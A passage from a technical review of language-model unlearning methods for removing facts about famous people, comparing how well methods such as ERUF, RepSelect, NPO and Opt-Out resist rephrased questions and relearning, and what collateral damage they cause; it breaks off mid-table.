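The researchers' own method, JensUn, brought these figures down to 16% and 6%. Like rejection tuning, it trains the model towards a refusal, "No idea", but it uses passages about the targets instead of questions. The result fits the explanation for rejection tuning's failure on blanks, although JensUn differs in other ways, including its loss function. JensUn also lowered accuracy on neighbour questions from about 60% to just over 40%.

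### Suppressing the person instead of the answer

A model can't be trained on every form of question, so Ye and colleagues tried to change what all the forms share, the model's internal representation of the person. They edit one table of weights so that the activations for "Stephen King" become those for someone else, such as Donald Trump, and the model answers with facts about Trump. On Llama 3, this lowered the probability of the correct answer by 71% on plain questions and 60% on fill-in-the-blank questions, more than any other method they tested, but by only 25% on multiple choice. Because the edit depends on the name, a question that describes King without naming him might still get the correct answer.

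In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tested questions that might bring back forgotten facts. Their method, the Entity Representation Unlearning Framework (ERUF), looks for a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes one person from others. They turned 604 facts about 11 music acts, including Beyoncé, Eminem and Queen, into 5,824 prompts. Some prompts ask for a fact, others ask the model to confirm one, and others suggest a false answer.

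As the model reads the prompts, the researchers record activations in its feed-forward layers, the parts that process each word separately after attention has combined information between words. For each act, they average the activations for prompts about that act, $S^+$, and for a comparison group, $S^-$, and take the difference:

$$d = \text{mean}(S^+) - \text{mean}(S^-)$$

The comparison group consists mostly of prompts about the other acts. Without them, the direction for Taylor Swift might just represent questions about singers in general. The separation was clearest in the middle and later layers, so the researchers intervened there.

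Let $v$ be the same direction scaled to length 1, and let $z$ measure how strongly the current activations $h$ point along it, in standard deviations from the usual value. The intervention then amounts to

$$h' = h - \sigma\big(k(z-\tau)\big)\,(v^\top h)\,v$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in DPO. It removes some of the component along $v$ and leaves the rest of $h$ alone. With the researchers' settings of $\tau = 3$ and $k = 1.6$, it removes under 1% of that component when $z = 0$, half when $z = 3$ and 96% when $z = 5$. Text that has nothing to do with the person should therefore pass through almost unchanged.

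Anyone with access to the model could switch this filter off, so Mahmood and colleagues use it to create training data. They record the model's answers with and without the filter, then use DPO and low-rank training to make the model prefer the filtered answers. Extra loss terms penalize the original factual answer and any probability the model gives the person's name, while others limit changes on unrelated prompts. The process takes about 15 hours for an 8-billion-weight model on one graphics processor.

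### Weakened, hidden or unstable

A model can avoid writing a person's name and still give related words a raised probability. To detect this, Mahmood and colleagues choose a set $K$ of up to ten words associated with the person, adding pieces of the name if there are too few. They add up the probability of these words over the first ten steps of the answer and compare it with the original model's:

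$$\text{EL10} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{10}\sum_{w \in K} p_u(w \mid x, y_{<t})}{\sum_{t=1}^{10}\sum_{w \in K} p_0(w \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A ratio of 0.05 means that the words have a twentieth of their original probability. If more than 5% of answers contain the person's name, the result counts as unstable. Otherwise, the knowledge counts as weakened when the ratio is below 1 and as hidden when it is above 1.

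| Method and model | Answers with the name | EL10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERUF, Llama 8B | 1.1% | 0.05 | Weakened |
| ERUF, Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.02 | Weakened |
| ERUF, Qwen 14B | 0.5% | 0.04 | Weakened |
| ERUF, Llama 3B | 0% | 3.1 | Hidden |
| ERUF, Qwen 8B | 3.3% | 11.0 | Hidden |
| ERUF, DeepSeek 3B | 45.6% | 15.4 | Unstable |
| ReGLU, Llama 8B | 1.5% | 13.1 | Hidden |
| LUNAR, Llama 8B | 56.1% | 7.6 | Unstable |
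| Opt-Out, Llama 8B | 50.0% | 1.6 | Unstable |
| SimNPO, Llama 8B | 72.7% | 0.8 | Unstable |

ReGLU and LUNAR also work on internal representations. Opt-Out comes from the paper that introduced ELUDe, and SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO. The two Qwen models treated with ERUF rarely name the person, but their ratios differ by a factor of about 300.

These labels can mislead, because a ratio of 0.99 would count as weakened, and a large ratio can come from tiny probabilities. In one run with a ratio of 10.4, the probability rose from about 0.00001 to 0.00013. The outcome also depends on the filter's settings. A more aggressive filter raised the average ratio from 0.06 to 9.8, while the share of answers with the name stayed the same.

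EL10 also partly measures what the training directly penalizes, which is the person's name. Without that penalty, the ratio rose from 0.07 to 1.3. In a separate test on Llama 8B, the probability of associated words fell by 96% over the first ten steps but by only 31% over thirty.

### Questions without the name

The recovery tests are more informative because they examine whole answers as well as probabilities. Mahmood and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about the same 11 acts in nine ways, many of which leave out the usual name. One prompt asks about a Detroit rapper associated with Slim Shady, for example. They counted a response as a recovery if it contained any known name for the target or at least 15% of the associated keywords, or if the model gave target words a probability of at least 0.02. These are the percentages of prompts that led to a recovery:

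| Type of prompt | Before | Opt-Out | SimNPO | ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a profile | 77.1 | 72.7 | 84.9 | 12.9 |
| Alias or nickname | 88.9 | 73.9 | 87.9 | 22.5 |
| Description | 69.7 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 21.3 |
| Clues about songs, roles or associates | 79.0 | 55.1 | 90.9 | 15.5 |
| Masked name | 40.0 | 45.5 | 38.2 | 21.7 |
| Pressure to answer | 69.7 | 59.4 | 70.9 | 34.1 |
| Imitation of a longer conversation | 41.9 | 63.0 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
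| Another language | 84.5 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 32.8 |
| Clue inside a question about someone else | 39.8 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 5.0 |
| All prompts | 63.9 | 54.4 | 74.6 | 20.2 |

ERUF had the lowest success rate for every type of prompt, but about a third of the prompts that pressed for an answer or used another language still succeeded. ReGLU and LUNAR did worse than the original model, with overall rates of 72.1% and 70.2%.

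The size of ERUF's advantage depends on how recovery is defined. If only answers that name the target count, the recovery rate is 9.5% for ERUF, 9.6% for ReGLU and 32.0% for the original model. ReGLU fails mainly on the keyword and probability criteria, and ERUF's training directly lowers some of those probabilities. The rule may also count a refusal as recovery if it repeats an alias from the prompt. Still, ReGLU is not a real alternative to ERUF because it made the model about 51% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity.

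Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that they compared ERUF with systems not tuned for these questions. The prompts may also have differed, since the percentages for profile requests are consistent with 70 prompts for the original model and ERUF but 66 for the other methods. This difference is too small to explain a gap between 54% and 20%, but it makes close comparisons unreliable.

RWKU is a more independent check, though the results cover only four singers. After ERUF, the average score fell from 74 to 36 on plain questions and from 54 to 28 on adversarial ones, but only from 79 to 60 on fill-in-the-blank prompts. For Taylor Swift, the fill-in-the-blank score fell only from 90 to 80. So although ERUF targets the person, it still leaves a gap between questions and blanks, smaller than the one seen after rejection tuning. ERUF's prompts are mostly questions and requests, so the direction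 it finds may partly reflect how a model represents a person when someone asks about them.

Mahmood and colleagues also report that ERUF reached a p-value of 0.99 on TOFU with no loss of utility, compared with 0.45 for SimNPO, although this was a single run. When they made the model forget five people and then five more, facts about the first five did not return. Internal activations changed 5.9 times as much on prompts about the targets as on unrelated prompts. Scores on six of eight general benchmarks moved by about half a point or less, and the other two fell by about four points. But ERUF also suppressed facts about some related musicians whom the model should have remembered, and all the experiments used models with weights compressed to 4 bits.

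### A minimal set of questions

To support a claim of forgetting, a test needs to ask for the same fact in several forms. For Stephen King's pseudonym, a reasonable minimum would include:

1. A blank to fill in: "Stephen King has also published as Richard ___."
2. A plain question about his pseudonym, with several paraphrases.
3. A multiple-choice question with a letter as the answer.
4. A question that identifies King only as the author of *The Stand*.
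5. A reverse question that gives "Richard Bachman" and asks for the novelist's usual name.
6. A version in another language, and one with a phrase that presses for an answer.

At least one form of the question should be unlike anything in the unlearning data. Otherwise a method like rejection tuning can pass because the test resembles its training. A fact should count as forgotten only if no form of the question brings it back, and answers should be judged by meaning. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, a language model judge agreed closely with people on 360 answers, while ROUGE-L agreed poorly.

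The test also needs neighbour questions in the same forms, since a model that refuses every plain question would otherwise look successful. It also needs an estimate of how often lucky guesses occur. If each of twenty wordings had an independent 5% chance of a correct guess, a model that knew nothing would get at least one right 64% of the time. But a model tends to repeat its guesses, so they are not independent, and the best estimate would come from asking equally guessable questions about people the model never learned about.

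Zaradoukas and colleagues point out that no list of questions covers every way of asking. They also say it is unclear whether their method erases knowledge or only makes it harder to retrieve. Questions alone can't show which it does, so researchers also use relearning tests and membership inference, which looks for traces of training text in a model's probabilities.

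## Are the facts gone from the model's weights or only from its answers?

Most methods seem to remove the facts only from the model's answers, not from its weights. When researchers retrain an unlearned model on some of the facts it should have forgotten, others usually come back too. Membership inference, an older kind of test, reveals much less.

### Judging by the loss

Membership inference estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. The simplest version uses the model's loss on the text, because a model usually predicts a text better if it was trained on it. After unlearning, passages about Stephen King should look like text that wasn't in the training data.

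RWKU includes 6,198 passages about its targets and 7,487 on unrelated subjects. Jin and colleagues expect a successful method to raise the loss on passages about the targets well above the loss on the unrelated ones. These are the average losses for Llama 3 8B. The methods that train the model changed all of its weights.

| Method | Passages about the target | Unrelated passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
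| Before unlearning | 226.7 | 230.4 | −3.7 |
| Instruction to feign ignorance | 247.1 | 258.4 | −11.3 |
| Steering of activations | 292.0 | 290.0 | 2.0 |
| Rejection tuning | 222.7 | 226.6 | −3.9 |
| DPO towards invented facts | 243.6 | 240.8 | 2.8 |
| NPO | 278.9 | 263.2 | 15.7 |
| Gradient ascent, self-written biographies | 258.6 | 231.0 | 27.6 |
| Gradient ascent, Wikipedia passages | 1,640.9 | 766.2 | 874.7 |

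Rejection tuning barely changed the difference. NPO raised the loss by 52 on the target but also by 33 on unrelated passages, so much of its effect was general. Gradient ascent on the biographies was more selective, raising the loss by 32 on the target and by less than 1 on unrelated passages. Jin and colleagues conclude that almost all the methods fail this test when they train on text the model wrote itself.

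Gradient ascent on Wikipedia passages passes the test easily, but its loss is higher than ignorance would explain. If the figures are totals over passages averaging about 140 words, as they appear to be, the original model gave each word of a passage about King roughly a 1-in-5 chance, and unlearning cut that to about 1 in 125,000. A model never trained on text about King would still find "was born in" easy to predict. The chance also fell on unrelated passages, from about 1 in 6 to 1 in 330, which forgetting King should not cause, so the training had damaged the model's ability to predict this kind of prose.

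Despite its high loss, the model didn't answer noticeably fewer questions about the target than the model trained on biographies, whose loss was about a sixth as high.

### Why loss says little about pretraining

Even before any unlearning, a model's loss on a text is a poor guide to whether the text was in its pretraining data. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports that in rigorous experiments, membership tests do no better than random guessing on pretraining data, although they work much better on fine-tuned models. Some earlier tests looked successful because they compared texts from before and after a model's cut-off date, and those texts also differ in topic and style.

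To avoid that problem, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, reran the last 50 billion words or word pieces of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and randomly added one document from each pair to the training data. They measured how often a test ranked a document the model had been trained on above one it hadn't. For documents that appeared once in training, tests that used only the trained model scored within 0.07 of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

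The researchers also had a nearly ideal reference model, the official version of the same run, which differed only in the documents they had swapped. Comparing the two models raised the ranking score to 0.767. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test detected only 3.8% of the seen ones.

Text is easier to detect when the model has seen it repeatedly. With papers that the model saw up to 32 times, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of exposures, and the test began to detect most of them somewhere between four and eight exposures. Popular Wikipedia passages probably appear many times in pretraining data, so the results for single exposures may understate how detectable passages about celebrities are. Pooling documents also makes detection easier. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was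 in the training data, and RWKU has about 31 passages per target. However, their test also needs similar unseen passages and a close reference model, which for a celebrity would be the retrained model that nobody can build. Using the original model as the reference would show how much the loss changed, but not what the loss would be if the model had never read about King.

Testing whether a passage was in the training data also differs slightly from testing whether the model knows a fact. A model can know where King was born without having been trained on the test passage. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that an unseen text can overlap heavily with training data, and that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the original wording.

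Another approach is to look at the model's activations. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognize forgotten texts from these activations, using TOFU's invented authors, news articles and Harry Potter material. The classifiers worked after all the major unlearning methods the researchers tested. This suggests that information remains, but a classifier might also succeed because unlearning itself changed how the model represents those texts. The internal changes that ERUF produces on prompts about its targets are similarly ambiguous.

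### Retraining on some facts to recover others

In the relearning test, researchers change the model's weights with further training and check which facts it can give again. Suppose a model has learned to withhold everything about King. Training it to answer questions about his novels may undo that habit, and it may then also give his mother's maiden name. If the retraining text doesn't reveal the name, the model must have stored it before the retraining.

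Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave the first clear statement of this test, starting from a definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948, but if it were 1949, the original model would have learned different weights. Unlearning has removed the fact if the final weights would be the same in both cases, apart from random variation in training. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, this means

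$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts.

The researchers used four collections of facts. The model had learned three of them in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events (such as Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975), exam questions, and questions about biological and computer security. The fourth was a set of random birth years for invented people, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning.

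They divided each collection into five groups of 157 facts and made Llama 3 8B forget all five. They then retrained it on four groups, $T$, and tested it on the fifth, $V$. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

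The methods tested were gradient ascent with a retain set, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on unwanted text. For pretrained facts, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% when accuracy on other subjects fell by no more than 5%. Even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on other subjects dropped to chance, retraining brought back most of the knowledge of historical dates.

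For the invented birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. To see what guessing would produce, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned any of the birthdays, and its best accuracy was 31.2%. If the original model knew nearly all of them, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what guessing would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tested only one collection of facts taught by fine-tuning.

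An earlier version of their paper reported that retraining recovered the birthdays too. Some names in that dataset appeared twice with different birth years, and the result changed after they replaced the duplicates in response to a reviewer's question.

The recovery rate doesn't correct for lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions and the unlearned model returned to 61.6%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the model would have regained only 81% of its accuracy above chance. This correction is too small to change the result for pretrained facts.

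Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could find facts they knew were still there. They taught a model the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts remained in the first half. The model also had to keep answering questions about other birthdays, so it couldn't withhold all of them. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%. After retraining on some of these, accuracy on the others rose to 83%.

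### Changing what retraining does not reach

*RepSelect* offers an explanation for why forgotten facts return so easily, along with an unlearning method of the same name. The method works on the feed-forward layers. For each table of weights, it adds up the gradients from the forget set and splits the total into separate patterns:

$$G = \sum_t g_t a_t^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation that enters the table at word $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the table's output. The second sum is a singular value decomposition. Each pattern pairs an input direction $v_i$ with an output direction $u_i$ and has strength $\sigma_i$.

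In biology texts, the strongest directions in the activations corresponded to common words and broad topics such as "virus" and "RNA". Much weaker ones responded to details such as a particular strain of rotavirus. Ordinary text also activates the strong directions, so changing them harms other knowledge. Much of the weight change from retraining is also along these directions. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 strongest received 34% of the weight change from retraining and 33% to 41% of the change from older unlearning methods, but only about 6% of the change from RepSelect. The older methods therefore mostly make changes that retraining can easily reverse.

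RepSelect weakens the 512 strongest patterns before it updates the weights. It divides by their relative strength once on the input side and once on the output side, so that

$$\sigma_i \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{\sigma_{512}^2}{\sigma_i}$$

A pattern ten times as strong as the 512th ends up a tenth as strong as the 512th. Patterns weaker than the 512th don't change. The method then makes one gradient ascent step with what is left. It needs no retain set, but it first trains a temporary low-rank addition on the forget set to bring out the unwanted knowledge, and discards the addition afterwards.

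For RWKU, the researchers made three models forget the first ten people together, using 801 passages. They stopped each unlearning method once the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text had moved a small, fixed distance from the original model's. They then retrained on a random 400 of the passages and measured the probability of the missing words in 164 fill-in-the-blank questions, taking the highest average over ten rounds.

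On all three models and all five datasets, RepSelect's reduction in answer probability after retraining was at least four times that of the best older method, with a median of ten times. This ratio can be large simply because the older method achieved almost nothing. If retraining left the original model at 40%, an older method at 39% and RepSelect at 30%, RepSelect's reduction would be ten times as large, but most of the knowledge would remain. One RWKU result suggests that much of it does remain. RepSelect variants were tested on Qwen3.5-9B. After retraining, the missing words still had an average probability of 23.8% with a variant that found its patterns in the retain set and weakened them more heavily, and 37.5% with the corresponding variant based on the forget set.

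The biology results for Llama 3.1 8B show how the methods differ. The first column gives the probability of the correct answer before retraining. The second gives the share of the reference answer's words that the model wrote after retraining, in any order.

| Method | Answer probability before retraining | Word recall after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 16.0% | 28.3% |
| SimNPO | 16.0% | 28.5% |
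| RMU | 15.9% | 27.9% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 14.4% | 27.3% |
| UNDIAL | 14.0% | 25.7% |
| NPO | 13.6% | 25.2% |
| RepSelect | 1.7% | 16.9% |

UNDIAL trains the model to copy its own predictions with the unwanted words made less likely. UNDIAL and the other older methods had removed little even before retraining, because the limit on side effects stopped them early. In a separate run, retraining raised NPO's answer probability only from 13.7% to 14.8%, and RepSelect's from 2.0% to 3.8%. These experiments show that the older methods can't remove much within a tight limit on damage, but not what would return after the much heavier NPO run of 2024, which lowered the score on neighbour questions from 90.7 to 72.6.

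### Remembered or taught again?

Retraining can also teach a model a fact, so a recovered answer is evidence of stored knowledge only if the retraining text didn't supply it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports a model that scored 78.9 before gradient ascent and 0 afterwards. Adversarial prompts, worked examples and rounding the weights to lower precision all left the score at 0.03 or less, while retraining brought it back to 78.2.

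Deeb and Roger test the model on facts held out from retraining, which are meant to be facts it couldn't infer from the retraining data. Knowing when Pac-Man came out, for example, doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos became king. They use a control model to check whether the held-out facts really are independent in this way. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) splits its forget set the same way, with 80% for retraining and 20% for testing.

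But facts that look independent may be related. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU's facts about invented authors into multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, even though it had never learned about those authors, because the questions share regularities that help a model guess. The same improvement in an unlearned model would have looked like old knowledge returning.

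The amount of retraining text also matters. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which the unlearning method RMU cut a model's accuracy on biology questions to 29.9%. Retraining on just five samples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five samples are very unlikely to contain the answers to hundreds of other questions, so most of that knowledge must have survived.

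RepSelect's biology test retrains the model on 94 questions and tests it on 95 different ones, but its RWKU test divides passages instead of facts. Several passages about King may mention that he was born in Portland, so retraining on half of them could teach the model that fact again. This makes the test harder for RepSelect, so its advantage over the other methods still holds. But when a fact about one of the ten people reappears after retraining, the test can't show that the model had kept it.

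Retraining the model on some facts about a person and testing it on others would help, though such facts are seldom independent. For example, a passage that places Stephen King's childhood in Maine makes "Portland" a better guess for his birthplace. A stricter test would hold out facts that are hard to infer, such as exact dates, and remove any passage that states them from the retraining text. It would also need an estimate of how much the same retraining helps a model that was never trained on the answers. Such a model is very hard to find for King, though it is easy to find when the facts are invented birthdays.

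### When nothing comes back

Some methods pass a held-out test. *Unlearning That Lasts* used JensUn, its refusal-based method, to unlearn facts on five topics, then retrained the model on two of them. On the other three, the model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Within a single topic, retraining on ten questions recovered the answer to only one of the other ten.

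A model can also fail to recover facts because it no longer works properly, so damage can look like successful removal in a relearning test, just as it can in a comparison of losses. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version made with RMU, whose behaviour had changed mainly on the unwanted subjects, regained about 27 percentage points of accuracy. Versions whose behaviour had changed a lot on general text regained little, because their general behaviour had collapsed.

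The wrong kind of retraining may also fail to recover facts that are still stored. Feng and colleagues found that models tended to recover from fewer examples when the retraining text had the same format as the unlearning text, so a test in another format could miss some facts. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, in which case retraining on some facts would not recover the rest.

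## What does forgetting a famous person cost the rest of the model?

A badly damaged model passes many tests of forgetting, so a forgetting score means little unless we also know what else the model has lost. It can lose knowledge connected with the person, such as who directed *The Shining*. It can also lose general capability, as measured by exam questions, reasoning and trivia, and its writing can become curt, repetitive or incoherent. These losses don't always occur together, and some methods leave exam scores almost unchanged but ruin the model's ability to answer trivia questions.

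### One person at a time

Jin and colleagues measured all three effects on Llama 3 8B. They tested general capability with MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and with tests of reasoning, resistance to common misconceptions, and trivia. They tested writing by giving the model everyday instructions and measuring how varied its phrases were. The scores below are averages over 100 people, removed one at a time, and higher scores are better. The methods that train the model changed all of its weights.

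| Method | Neighbour questions | MMLU | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Trivia | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.7 | 65.7 | 42.3 | 36.8 | 53.5 | 705.8 |
| Gradient ascent, self-written biographies | 79.0 | 64.9 | 42.0 | 35.9 | 52.5 | 705.1 |
| Gradient ascent, Wikipedia passages | 68.1 | 65.5 | 39.7 | 37.8 | 41.9 | 692.4 |
| NPO | 72.6 | 64.8 | 41.5 | 34.9 | 41.2 | 712.2 |
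| DPO towards invented facts | 55.2 | 64.1 | 42.0 | 31.5 | 25.8 | 725.9 |
| Rejection tuning | 67.4 | 65.4 | 41.4 | 34.9 | 59.3 | 588.1 |
| Steering of activations | 42.6 | 64.8 | 26.3 | 37.6 | 17.9 | 703.7 |
| Instruction to feign ignorance | 55.7 | 63.6 | 39.3 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 705.0 |

Gradient ascent on biographies the model wrote itself did the least harm. It hardly changed general capability, and most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. After unlearning Mark Cuban, the model gave the original name of Broadcast.com, which he co-founded, as NetChannel instead of AudioNet, and the price Yahoo! paid for it as $4.4 billion instead of $5.7 billion. Gradient ascent makes every word in a biography less probable, including the words about Cuban's companies.

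NPO went further and lowered the trivia score by 12 points. Its sample answers often replace a name with a similar one and then ramble. Asked who recorded "You Oughta Know", the model named the Alan Parsons Project, added "No, just kidding!" and then named Alan Parsons. If it also does this on unrelated questions, both the wrong names and the rambling would lower its trivia score, because that score (F1) penalizes missing words and superfluous ones.

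DPO more than halved the trivia score. It trains the model to prefer a made-up biography to a true one, and Jin and colleagues suggest that this encourages the model to make things up in general. DPO also reduced truthfulness more than any other method, which fits that explanation.

Steering did even worse on trivia. The shift in activations comes from a novice prompt, which includes permission to "feel free to fabricate information" about the target, and the researchers applied that shift to every question, including those not about the target. Steering also hurt reasoning, probably because the model has to write out its steps in that test and the shift affects every word. The instruction to feign ignorance also lowered the neighbour score by 35 points without changing any weights, because the model applied it too broadly. For example, the model said it was unfamiliar with the price of Broadcast.com.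 Deleting the instruction would undo this damage.

Rejection tuning raised the trivia score, perhaps because training on one-line refusals made the model's answers shorter and F1 rewards brevity. But it lowered fluency from 705.8 to 588.1. That score averages the entropy of the two-word and three-word phrases in an answer,

$$H = -\sum_g f(g)\log_2 f(g)$$

where $f(g)$ is the share of the answer's phrases that are $g$. If no phrase repeats, the entropy is just the logarithm of the number of phrases. Assuming the scores are in hundredths of a bit, as they appear to be, 705.8 corresponds to about 133 different phrases and 588.1 to about 59. The drop could therefore mean that the answers became much shorter, more repetitive, or both.

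Entropy also doesn't measure whether text makes sense or is true. A random list of words would score well, and DPO, which trains the model on fiction, got the highest fluency score. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses a more informative check. It measures repetition separately and has a judge score the original and unlearned models' replies to the same prompts. If the unlearned model wins far fewer than half of these comparisons, its writing has probably got worse.

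The trivia results did not carry over to Phi-3 Mini, which scored only 15.1 before unlearning, so its score had little room to fall. It scored between 13.5 and 15.4 after every method. Unlearning still damaged neighbouring knowledge, as it did in Llama 3. DPO caused the most damage on Phi-3, cutting the neighbour score from 58.3 to 40.1, though the researchers did not test steering on that model. Differences of about a point are too small to rely on in either model, because Jin and colleagues report no error bars and give the unmodified Llama 3 a truthfulness score of 36.8 in one place and 37.5 in another.

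### The exchange rate

One way to compare methods is to divide the points lost on the target by the points lost on its neighbours. On Llama 3, gradient ascent lowered scores by 37.7 points on the target and 11.7 on its neighbours, a ratio of 3.2. NPO lowered them by 53.4 and 18.1, a ratio of 3.0.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| NPO | 3.0 | 4.0 |
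| Rejection tuning | 2.0 | almost no forgetting |
| Instruction to feign ignorance | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| DPO towards invented facts | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Steering of activations | 0.9 | not tested |

The ratio helps expose methods that barely distinguish the target from its neighbours, such as steering, which lowered the neighbours' scores more than the target's. But it can't rank gradient ascent and NPO, because their order differs between the two models. A method can also get a high ratio while forgetting very little. One that took a single point off the target's score and a tenth of a point off the neighbours' would have a ratio of 10 and be useless. The damage per point forgotten probably also varies with how much is forgotten. On Llama 3, NPO took 15.7 more points off the target's score than gradient ascent did and 6.4 more off the neighbours', a ratio of only 2.5 for the extra forgetting, although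 two different methods needn't share the same trade-off.

Low-rank training, which changes the model less, didn't reliably improve the ratio, which rose from 3.2 to 3.4 for gradient ascent but fell from 3.0 to 2.5 for NPO.

Gradient ascent and DPO can be compared fairly because both happened to end with a score of 41.9 on the target. After gradient ascent, the model scored 79.0 on neighbour questions and 52.5 on trivia, while after DPO it scored 55.2 and 25.8. At this level of forgetting on this model, DPO, which trains towards invented facts, is the worse choice.

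*PreUnlearn* defines a similar ratio for passages of text, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words among which the model is choosing. If unlearning multiplies perplexity by $m_f$ on the forget set and by $m_e$ on some other text, the collateral damage ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\log m_e}{\log m_f}$$

A value of 0 means the model got no worse on the other text, and 1 means it got as much worse there as on the forget set. The researchers built 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, spread over ten topics, and unlearned each set separately. Gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B multiplied perplexity by an average of 5.2 on the forget set, 3.8 on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 on other topics. Putting these averages into the formula gives about 0.8 for the same topic and 0.5 for the others.

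The model also answered multiple-choice questions about the passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on passages about the same topic and 2.9 on passages about other topics. These forget sets cover topics instead of people, so the figures don't show how much removing Stephen King would damage the model. But the drop on other topics suggests that testing the model only on the subjects most closely related to him would miss some of the damage.

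### Removing many people together

Jin and colleagues also tested unlearning 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people in one run, as a company that received several requests might prefer to do. They made two passes through the forget set instead of three and lowered the learning rates to avoid collapse. Gradient ascent still began to collapse at 30 people. DPO and NPO failed to complete the unlearning, apparently leaving scores on both the targets and their neighbours close to the original values. Rejection tuning was more stable and had no significant effect on neighbouring knowledge.

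The amount of training helps explain the collapse. If everyone's biographies are about the same length, two passes over 30 people involve 20 times as much text as three passes over one person. Gradient ascent keeps suppressing facts the model has already lost while it works on the rest, so a larger forget set means more unnecessary damage. Rejection tuning largely stops changing the model once it gives the refusal, because the loss approaches zero, and the same refusal works for all 50 people. But its stability is not evidence of thorough forgetting. When *Unlearning That Lasts* used rejection tuning on ten people, most of the facts could still be recovered under some wording. The paper also found that some of RWKU's training settings did not transfer well to batches, so poor batch results may partly reflect poor settings.

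Hu and colleagues put all 200 people in one forget set of 4,000 biographies. Gradient ascent cut the model's composite score for general capability and fluency from 63.5 to 24.5, and adding a retain set raised it only to 28.0. NPO with a retain set kept the score at 60.5 but removed much less knowledge of the targets.

Removal requests could also arrive one after another, and the damage from the first may not predict the damage from later ones. Hu and colleagues simulated this with TOFU's invented authors, enlarging the forget set from 2 authors to 10 and then 20. By the third round, NPO and RMU had each reduced model utility by about 0.15, compared with 0.08 for SHRED.

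### Opt-Out and the distance from the original weights

If unlearning does harm by changing weights the model needs for other things, an obvious remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from its original weights. Choi and colleagues do this in Opt-Out. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + \lambda\,\text{SW}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

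The NPO term makes answers about the target less probable, and the retain term trains the model as usual on material it should keep. The last term, scaled by $\lambda = 0.1$, measures how far the current weights $\theta$ are from the original weights $\theta_0$.

SW stands for sliced Wasserstein distance. The ordinary Wasserstein distance between two collections of points is the least average distance the points in one must move to match the other. For single numbers, it is easy to calculate by sorting both lists and pairing them in order. Between (1, 4, 9) and (3, 5, 9), the paired differences are 2, 1 and 0, so the average move is 1. Points with many coordinates have no such order, and the time needed to find the best pairing for $n$ points grows as $n^3\log n$. The sliced version projects the points onto a random line, which turns each into a single number, then sorts and pairs them. It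 repeats this for many random lines and averages the results.

This penalty is a strange way to protect a model, because it ignores which weight has which value. If weights of (1, 4, 9) became (4, 1, 9), the distance would be zero even though two weights had changed. Euclidean distance would count both changes. Choi and colleagues suggest that their penalty permits large changes to weights that matter for forgetting and limits changes to weights that matter for everything else. But the distance doesn't identify those weights, so the argument for the penalty depends on the results.

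They removed one person at a time and averaged the results over five people. The retain set combined questions about the target's neighbours with 50,000 general instructions. Eight tests then measured what Llama 3.1 8B could still do:

| Test | Before | Gradient ascent, no retain set | NPO with retain set | Opt-Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
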